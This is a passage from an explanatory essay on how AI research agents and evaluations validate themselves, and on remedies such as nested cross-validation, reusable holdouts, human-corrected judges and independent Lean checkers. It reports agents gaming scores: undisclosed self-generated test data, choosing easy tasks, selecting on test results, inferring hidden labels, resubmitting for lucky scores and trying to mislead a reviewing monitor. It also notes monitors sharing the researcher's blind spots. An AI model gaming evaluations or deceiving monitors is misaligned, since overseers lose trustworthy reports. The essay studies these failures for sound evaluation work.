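The AI Scientist exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs. It reported 80.3% once and 100% twice where the ceiling was 80%, and 97.5% and 100% where it was 70%. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had accessed the test labels. In all five runs, the AI Scientist had instead used either a sample of the data or data it had generated, and it did not always disclose this.

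The perfect scores probably came from testing on data that the system had generated itself. A random sample of the original data would contain about the same share of flipped labels as the full set, so a system could hardly score 100% on it unless the sample was tiny. Generated data would contain no flipped labels. Luo and colleagues do not count this as leakage, but it is a case of self-validation.

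The runs that scored below the ceiling could still have contained leaks. Agent Laboratory once scored 73.7% where the ceiling was 80%. An imperfect classifier that didn't use the test labels could get that score, but so could a program that copied about half of them and guessed the rest.

A system can also make its results look better by choosing an easy test. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 versions of the task, in five tiers of difficulty, and asked them to pick four. When the list included the best earlier score on each version, 47% of the AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest tier, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy versions. In 82% of its selections it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered.

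### Choosing by the test score

Both systems have a component that judges completed experiments and picks the best one to develop or report, and in both, this component has access to the test scores. To find out whether it uses them, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects for each system. From each project they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They had the component choose among the five. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the component choose again. A component that ignored test scores would have made the same choice both times.

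| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, whereas the AI Scientist compares all five at once, which may be why the reversal affected the AI Scientist more.

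Once the test score has influenced the choice of model, it is no longer independent evidence about that model. The choice can still be reasonable, because a model that does very well on validation data and badly on test data may have a real fault.

The experiment also doesn't show how much this habit inflates results in practice, because few real projects would produce such contradictory scores. If five candidates were each right 70% of the time, the best-of-many calculation puts the top score about 0.5 percentage points too high on the full test set of 10,000 cases, and 3.8 points too high on a sample of 200. A system that shrinks its test set to save time therefore also inflates the score of the candidate it selects.

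### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check projects for four such faults: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selection on the test score. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. When given only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. When also given the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time. The improvement was largest for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%.

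The leakage result is partly artificial because neither system had leaked test data. Luo and colleagues added the fault by hand, changing the code and the logs to match. If they left the papers alone, the papers could not have revealed the leak. Real papers can be more informative, since most of the reviews Kapoor and Narayanan collected found leaks from the text alone.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the faulty ones. If only one project in ten had a given fault, more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The auditor could help a journal decide which submissions a person should examine, but its verdict alone would be weak evidence.

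### How much a score gives away

Seeing scores does not always do much harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents could not read the validation set used to score their models. In one version, agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. These agents did at least as well as those that received full scores, so they did not need detailed information about the validation set to make progress.

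Such sparse replies also limit how far the agent can fit the validation data. Suppose an agent submits 50 models and seven of them set a record. The first always does, so the other six records can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways. The agent's choices depend on the validation data only through this pattern, so it could have ended with at most 14 million different models. For N possible models and n validation cases, the validation score is unlikely to differ from the true accuracy by more than

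√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of N, it grows slowly. With 5,000 cases and an overall δ of 0.05 divided equally among the seven records, it is 2.4 points for the first model, which involved no selection, and 4.7 points for the last.

But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a validation result more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Bertran and colleagues then gave fresh agents only the training data and a short description of each method. These agents largely reproduced the genuine gains, but the gains from exploiting the validation data disappeared. As with Kaggle and the contaminated benchmarks, the danger was much greater when the answers themselves were accessible.

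Noise in validation scores can also look like overfitting. Earlier research agents that entered past Kaggle contests would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts if they had chosen final entries by test score instead of validation score. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to unreliable scoring, not memorised data. The agents had reported their own scores, and a bug or a lucky split of the data could give a poor candidate the highest score.

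*AIRA2* tested every candidate on the same hidden cases during the search and kept a second hidden set for the final choice. With this design, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours. This fits the formula for selection on the score, because luck that all candidates share does not affect which one wins. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that the gap grows with the variety of validation methods among the candidates, not with the number of submissions, but does not test this.

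### Nine researchers with unlimited submissions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic found that agents can also look for weaknesses in the scoring itself (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). They studied alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this problem by having a small language model, the teacher, label training data for a larger one, the student. The aim is for the student to become better than the teacher's faulty labels would suggest.

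The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75. Dividing by the 20-point gap also magnifies luck, since each point of accuracy gained by chance adds 0.05 to the PGR.

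The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The agents did not have the test labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and exploited the scores in the same ways.

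One of those ways was to choose random seeds by their test scores. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Luck in one round can then carry over to the next, because the new models learn from one that happened to suit the test cases. Agents also used the returned scores to work out some of the test labels.

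Agents also found ways to get correct answers without solving the intended problem. Two further tasks in Wen and colleagues' study involved judging whether maths solutions and pieces of code were correct. In maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In coding, the agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were more often correct. They also ran the code on their own tests to find the right label. Their accuracy was real, but it was not evidence that a weak teacher can train a strong student.

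The test sets included harder cases or cases from different sources, which should have exposed methods that worked only on familiar data. The shortcuts in maths and coding worked on those cases too, presumably because all the data shared the same regularities. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the shortcut entries.

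Because the maths and coding data were so easy to exploit, Wen and colleagues had the agents search on the chat data and used maths and coding to check whether the results carried over. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not to its components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. They show that the best method's success on the chat test was not just luck, though its advantage was much less certain on other data.

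Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's preferences, then revises the labels and trains on them. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

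They attribute this to Sonnet 4's preferences between replies being too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they drew out those preferences badly, because they asked for an immediate choice between A and B without letting the model reason first. They also think the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models the agents used to develop them.

The trial does not show which explanation is right, and it did not test the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic calls the tested idea the agents' most effective method, but that method's PGR on the chat data was 0.78 in the technical account.

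### A hidden benchmark and a separate audit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a second Anthropic study with a stricter design. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

This time the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate evaluator tested it. The agents never saw the test cases, so they could not adjust their answers to individual ones. For each behaviour, the evaluator used three to five benchmarks and measured how much training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10%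 on another would score 30%, and one that made no progress on one of its benchmarks would score zero.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and the system froze the text before any result came in. This prevents an agent from inventing a rationale for a lucky result, but not from trying many methods.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept a further benchmark for each behaviour in files the agents had no permission to read. They used it to choose among the leading methods, and acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice. They then ran a final audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios that might provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the result. They did not use this audit to select anything.

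The table shows the best result Chen, Wen and Kirchner report for each behaviour on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
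| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
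| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each behaviour also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. In the Petri audit, the methods made the models safer for almost every behaviour and conversation length. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, too.

The percentages in the table are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 150 equally good methods each raised a model's true score from 60% to 80% on four benchmarks of 200 cases, about the average size in the study. Each would actually close half of the gap, but if their luck were independent, the best would appear to close about 59% of it. The real methods varied in quality, which reduces the inflation. Luck of this size could matter for sycophancy but could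 not account for most of the gain on deception.

Seeing the test scores matters more for the comparison with people. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for every behaviour. But unlike the agents, the researchers could not see their scores and try again, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison.

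### Limits of the stricter design

Hiding the test cases did not ensure that a higher score meant better behaviour in general. In a separate run on prompt injection, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than the original model. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had a similar result, with almost no average gain on the benchmarks they had not used. The methods had probably improved what the chosen benchmark measured, rather than benefiting from luck or leakage, but what it measured was narrower than the behaviour it stood for.

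Even with several benchmarks, a top ranking may mean little. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited methods from different points on the leaderboard for two behaviours, with 100 conversations each. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Model or method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
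| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Selection on the score would produce this pattern if the best methods differed mainly in luck or in how well they fitted the particular benchmarks. But there were too few audits to show whether progress stopped or only slowed, and the team leaves the question open.

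Small samples also weakened the check on whether training had damaged the models' other abilities. The evaluator rejected a method only if its score on general knowledge, maths or following instructions was clearly below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. All ten reported methods passed, although their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could detect only large losses, so passing it did not show that a model's abilities were unchanged.

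Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.8 was both researcher and monitor. Before each training run, one copy read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. After the runs, another copy reviewed the records that an initial scan had flagged as suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), none of which involved a method that the study reported as a success. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

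The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. A copy of the same model may overlook what the researcher overlooked, or accept the same poor excuse, since even different models often share errors. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The Petri audit was independent of the selection, but its auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any mistaken idea of good behaviour that Claude models share could have affected both the methods and the audit.

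In one further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner dropped the separate audit. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the 65% is the best of many attempts on the same measure.

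## How an independent test is restored, and what it costs

Repeating the Petri audit on new scenarios would remove the effect of luck on the 65% result in that last experiment. It would not remove errors that Claude models share, because a Claude model would again be the judge, so the testers would also need some verdicts from another source. If the answers themselves had leaked, the testers would need to hide them better and audit the logs.

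### Nested cross-validation

Researchers often select on the score while tuning a method. They try many settings, estimate the error of each by cross-validation, and report the lowest estimate. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated data. Each dataset had 40 patients in two equal groups and 6,000 gene measurements that did not differ between the groups, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new patients. With a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the lowest estimated error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets. These low estimates came from tuning two settings and not from the fault that Ambroise and McLachlan found, because Varma and Simon had chosen the genes separately for each held-out patient.

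Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating the tuning as part of the training:

1. Divide the samples into outer folds and hold one out.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation within the remaining samples to choose the settings.
3. Train a model with those settings on all the remaining samples, and score it once on the held-out fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.

Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the error on independent data, whether or not the genes held any real information. The idea is older than their paper. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

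The score measures the whole procedure, as it does with the choice of predictors. To get a model to use, the researcher runs the tuning once more on all the data.

Restoring an independent test through nested cross-validation takes more computing time. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of models to train during tuning as the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of settings. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 settings, that is 2,500 models, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation.

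A researcher who only wants to pick the best method can often skip the extra computation of nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary (flat) cross-validation using 12 types of classifier on 115 datasets. Flat cross-validation generally picked a classifier that was about as good for practical purposes, provided the methods had few settings to tune. Its scores are too high, so the winning score should not be published as an estimate of performance, but the ranking stays the same if all the scores are inflated by similar amounts.

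Nested cross-validation works only for choices that a program can repeat. Training a large language model 2,500 times is too expensive, and no program can reproduce the hunches that lead a researcher to change the method after a disappointing result. If the researcher then reruns the nested procedure and reports the better score, that score is again biased by selection.

### Limiting what a test reveals

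The traditional answer is to collect new test data after every such decision. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, looked for a way to reuse the same data safely. To show how quickly reuse can go wrong, they generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. An imaginary analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out cases, but its true accuracy was 50%.

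Each feature alone predicts only about 50.6% of the held-out labels. But the analyst used those labels to choose 500 features that all happen to predict them slightly better than chance, and these small advantages add up.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, or Thresholdout, gives the analyst access to the held-out data only through a program. The analyst asks how well a model or feature does. If its training and held-out scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training score, which the analyst could already compute. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst cannot learn much from queries where the two scores differ by almost exactly that amount.

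With a threshold of 4 points, this prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, where 20 features had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. But the answers can be wrong by about the size of the threshold. The settings in these simulations were also looser than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for public leaderboards. After each new entry, the organiser's program does the following:

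1. Measure the entry's error on the hidden cases.
2. Compare it with the lowest error announced so far.
3. If the new error is lower by more than a fixed step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and announce it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best announced error is 20%. An entry with an error of 19.4% gets the reply "20%", so the entrant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement. An entry with an error of 18.7% gets the reply "19%". Since the error cannot fall below zero, the program can announce only about 100 new records, however many entries it receives. This limits what entrants can learn, much as the sparse replies did in Bertran and colleagues' experiments.

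Ordinary leaderboards reveal more than the Ladder does. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which an entrant submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would appear to be about 61% accurate but would do no better than chance on new cases. In their simulations, the Ladder's error was no larger than the margin by which the best random list beats 50% by chance, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

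They also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. Entrants had overfitted very little, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm in an honest contest. The evidence that it stops a determined entrant comes from the simulated attack.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee holds however entrants build their models, provided that the hidden cases are a random sample of the cases the claim is about and that entrants learn about the labels only through the announcements. It covers only the best score so far, not the score of each entry, and it is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 hidden cases, 1,000 entries and the most favourable step, the guarantee is only that the announced best error is within about 16 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 models fixed before anyone saw a score, the margin would be 2.3 points.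 The Ladder may do much better than this in practice, but an organiser who wants a tight guarantee needs a great deal of data.

Extra accounts make this worse if each has its own record on the leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine research agents that pool their findings could have the same effect as one entrant with nine accounts.

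### Correcting a judge with human labels

All of these methods assume the labels are accurate, so they do not help when a judge model supplies the labels and shares the system's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations nevertheless treat a judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections.

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to measure the judge's error and subtract it. People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

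accuracy = judge's average on the large set + mean of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample

where a verdict is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The model that was right 70% of the time scored 84.2% against a reference that shared its errors. Suppose that reference is a judge that grades 10,000 answers, and people label 400 more. Among the 400, the judge will on average accept about 65 answers that people reject (the 16.2% on which model and judge make the same mistake) and reject about 8 that people accept. The mean difference between the human labels and the judge's grades is (8 − 65)/400, or about −14.2 points. Adding this to the judge's 84.2% brings the estimate down to 70%.

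The method has removed the bias, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the small sample. The difference between the two verdicts is +1 on 2% of answers, −1 on 16.2% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.182 − 0.142² = 0.162. Over 400 answers, that gives a standard error of √(0.162/400), or 2.0 points. The judge's average on 10,000 answers adds almost no further error. If the testers had ignored the judge and used only the 400 human labels, the standard error would have been √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points. They would have needed about 500 human labels to match the combined estimate, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts saved them about 100 labels.

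Some of the same researchers later refined the method to give the judge's verdicts less than full weight, because a poor judge can add more noise than information. The next table applies both versions to the judge in this example and to one that is right just as often but errs independently of the model.

| Judge | Standard error, original version | Human labels needed to match it | Standard error, weighted version | Human labels needed to match it |
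|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the model's errors | 2.04 points | 502 | 1.94 points | 557 |
| Errs independently | 1.97 points | 541 | 1.71 points | 722 |

With the best weighting, the independent judge saves twice as many labels as the judge that shares the system's errors. The correction can remove the bias that shared errors cause, but it cannot show whether an answer the second judge accepts is right or is a mistake that judge shares with the system. Only a person can tell which.

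The labels must come from the very model under test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds its correction on two rates: how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. In the simplest form of such a correction,

accuracy = (judge's average − rate for wrong answers) / (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers)

The judge in the example accepts 97.1% of the model's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, so the formula gives an accuracy of (84.2 − 54)/(97.1 − 54), or 70%. If the testers had instead measured these rates on a model whose errors were independent of the judge's, they would have found 80% and 6.7%, and the formula would have given the first model an accuracy of 106%. That result is impossible, but a smaller mismatch would produce a believable number that was still wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* allows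 for rates that differ between kinds of question, which helps with part of this problem.

Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An example with yes-or-no questions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 99% of the time and never err on the same question, which is the best case for the testers. They disagree on 2% of the questions. Whenever they agree, both are right, so all the model's errors are in that 2%. But the judge is wrong on half of those questions, and its verdicts don't show which half. Even with the best possible correction, each human label is worth only 1.98 labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge were each right only 70% of the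 time, the best case would be 1.4.

The limit does not apply to the judge in the longer example, which is more accurate than the model, but the saving is still small because of the shared errors. The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also smaller than the theoretical maximum. A company evaluating a new model that is better than every available judge still needs at least half of the human labels it hoped to avoid, and people may be slow, expensive or wrong on difficult work. If people and the judge share a misconception, the correction does not remove it.

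### Measurements that fail differently

The human labels help because people usually make different mistakes from the judge. For the same reason, a crude instrument can be a better reference than a precise one. In the temperature example, a system with a typical error of 3 degrees appeared to have an error of only 1.8 degrees because the reference shared much of that error. Suppose a tester replaces the reference with a cheap thermometer whose errors are unrelated to the system's but have a spread of 4 degrees, twice the old reference's. The measured squared error is now 9 + 16 = 25. If the tester knows the thermometer's spread, they can subtract 16 to get 9, and the square root gives the correct error of 3 degrees.

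The tester can find that spread by placing two such thermometers side by side. If their errors are independent, the average squared difference between their readings is twice the average squared error of each. A test that uses a crude instrument needs more cases. With 1,000 readings, the estimate of the system's error would typically fall between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees.

Weather stations provide an independent test for AI weather models, and raw scanner measurements do so for MRI algorithms. Often, though, nobody can make the independent measurement. Nobody can go back to 1985 and place instruments over an ocean, for example. A dentist could check the labels on an X-ray against a three-dimensional scan, but that would expose the patient to more radiation. Even where independent measurements exist, they may leave gaps, as weather stations do.

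### A proof that a computer checks

Mathematics allows a stricter check. People and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language. Its kernel, the component that checks proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from Lean's rules. The check does not depend on how anyone found the proof, and it rejects a faulty argument however persuasive it is.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½.

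The next day, Lean's users and the contributors to its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
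3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid, according to several separately written checkers.

The third point needs its own test because a library of this size could redefine a term so that a line resembling the Riemann hypothesis means something easier to prove. The community wrote a short file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches that statement exactly.

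*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks as they ran. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files it uses are byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64.

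### Why one checker was not enough

Lean's kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers therefore recommend checking a proof with several separately written programs, hoping they will not all have the same bug. This is another example of N-version programming. An incident in July 2026 tested that hope.

Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of a definition, and the disproof put an expression there that nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel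 because its author had carried over that part of the design.

Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that failed together because the students had misunderstood the same problem. Here, two checkers with no mistake in common failed on the same proof because it combined a weakness in each. Low rates of accidental failure offer little protection against a search for inputs that defeat both programs. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked, so the danger may be small so far.

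Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, responded to the incident by questioning the value of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a specialised AI had found several other bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately searching for bugs, so this is not quite the case Paulson was asking for, but it is good evidence that a second checker catches many errors that a kernel lets through.

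By the time of the Riemann proof, Lean's developers had built con-leche, which De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes as the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let a false proof through, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. It does not rule out faults in the software that translates con-leche into a running program, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in a different programming language.

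Some self-validation remains. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, the official kernel checked that proof, and Sutherland ran the Riemann checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But accepting Alpöge's proof does not depend on Claude's judgement at any of these points. Other people wrote nanoda and several of the other checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof and rerun these checkers on it.

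### What people still have to check

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the theorem would be trivially true, and every checker would correctly accept its proof.

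For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the work required unusually little effort. The statement is one line long, given Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Other statements are much harder to check. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition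 would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, so the proof does provide some evidence. It is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove, and an independent human reader is most useful for catching those.

A formal proof can also be valid without supporting the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that even a complete Lean proof may not follow the written argument, and that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The objection matters to readers who want to trust or learn from the written proof, but it does not refute the theorem, because a valid formal proof of the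 right statement establishes the theorem even if the written proof is wrong.

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most purposes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The burden has shifted from writing proofs to checking them. Xena describes an attempt to compile that proof that ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers will not work for the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

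Formal proof is unavailable for most of the systems in the earlier cases, because nobody can define in logic what it means for a patient to have cancer or for a chatbot's reply to be helpful. Software is a partial exception, because a proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But the specification is then the reference, and the proof doesn't check whether the specification is correct. If the person or model that wrote the hotel-booking specification forgot to count the last day, the proof would guarantee that the program counts a stay from 3 to 5 March as two days.
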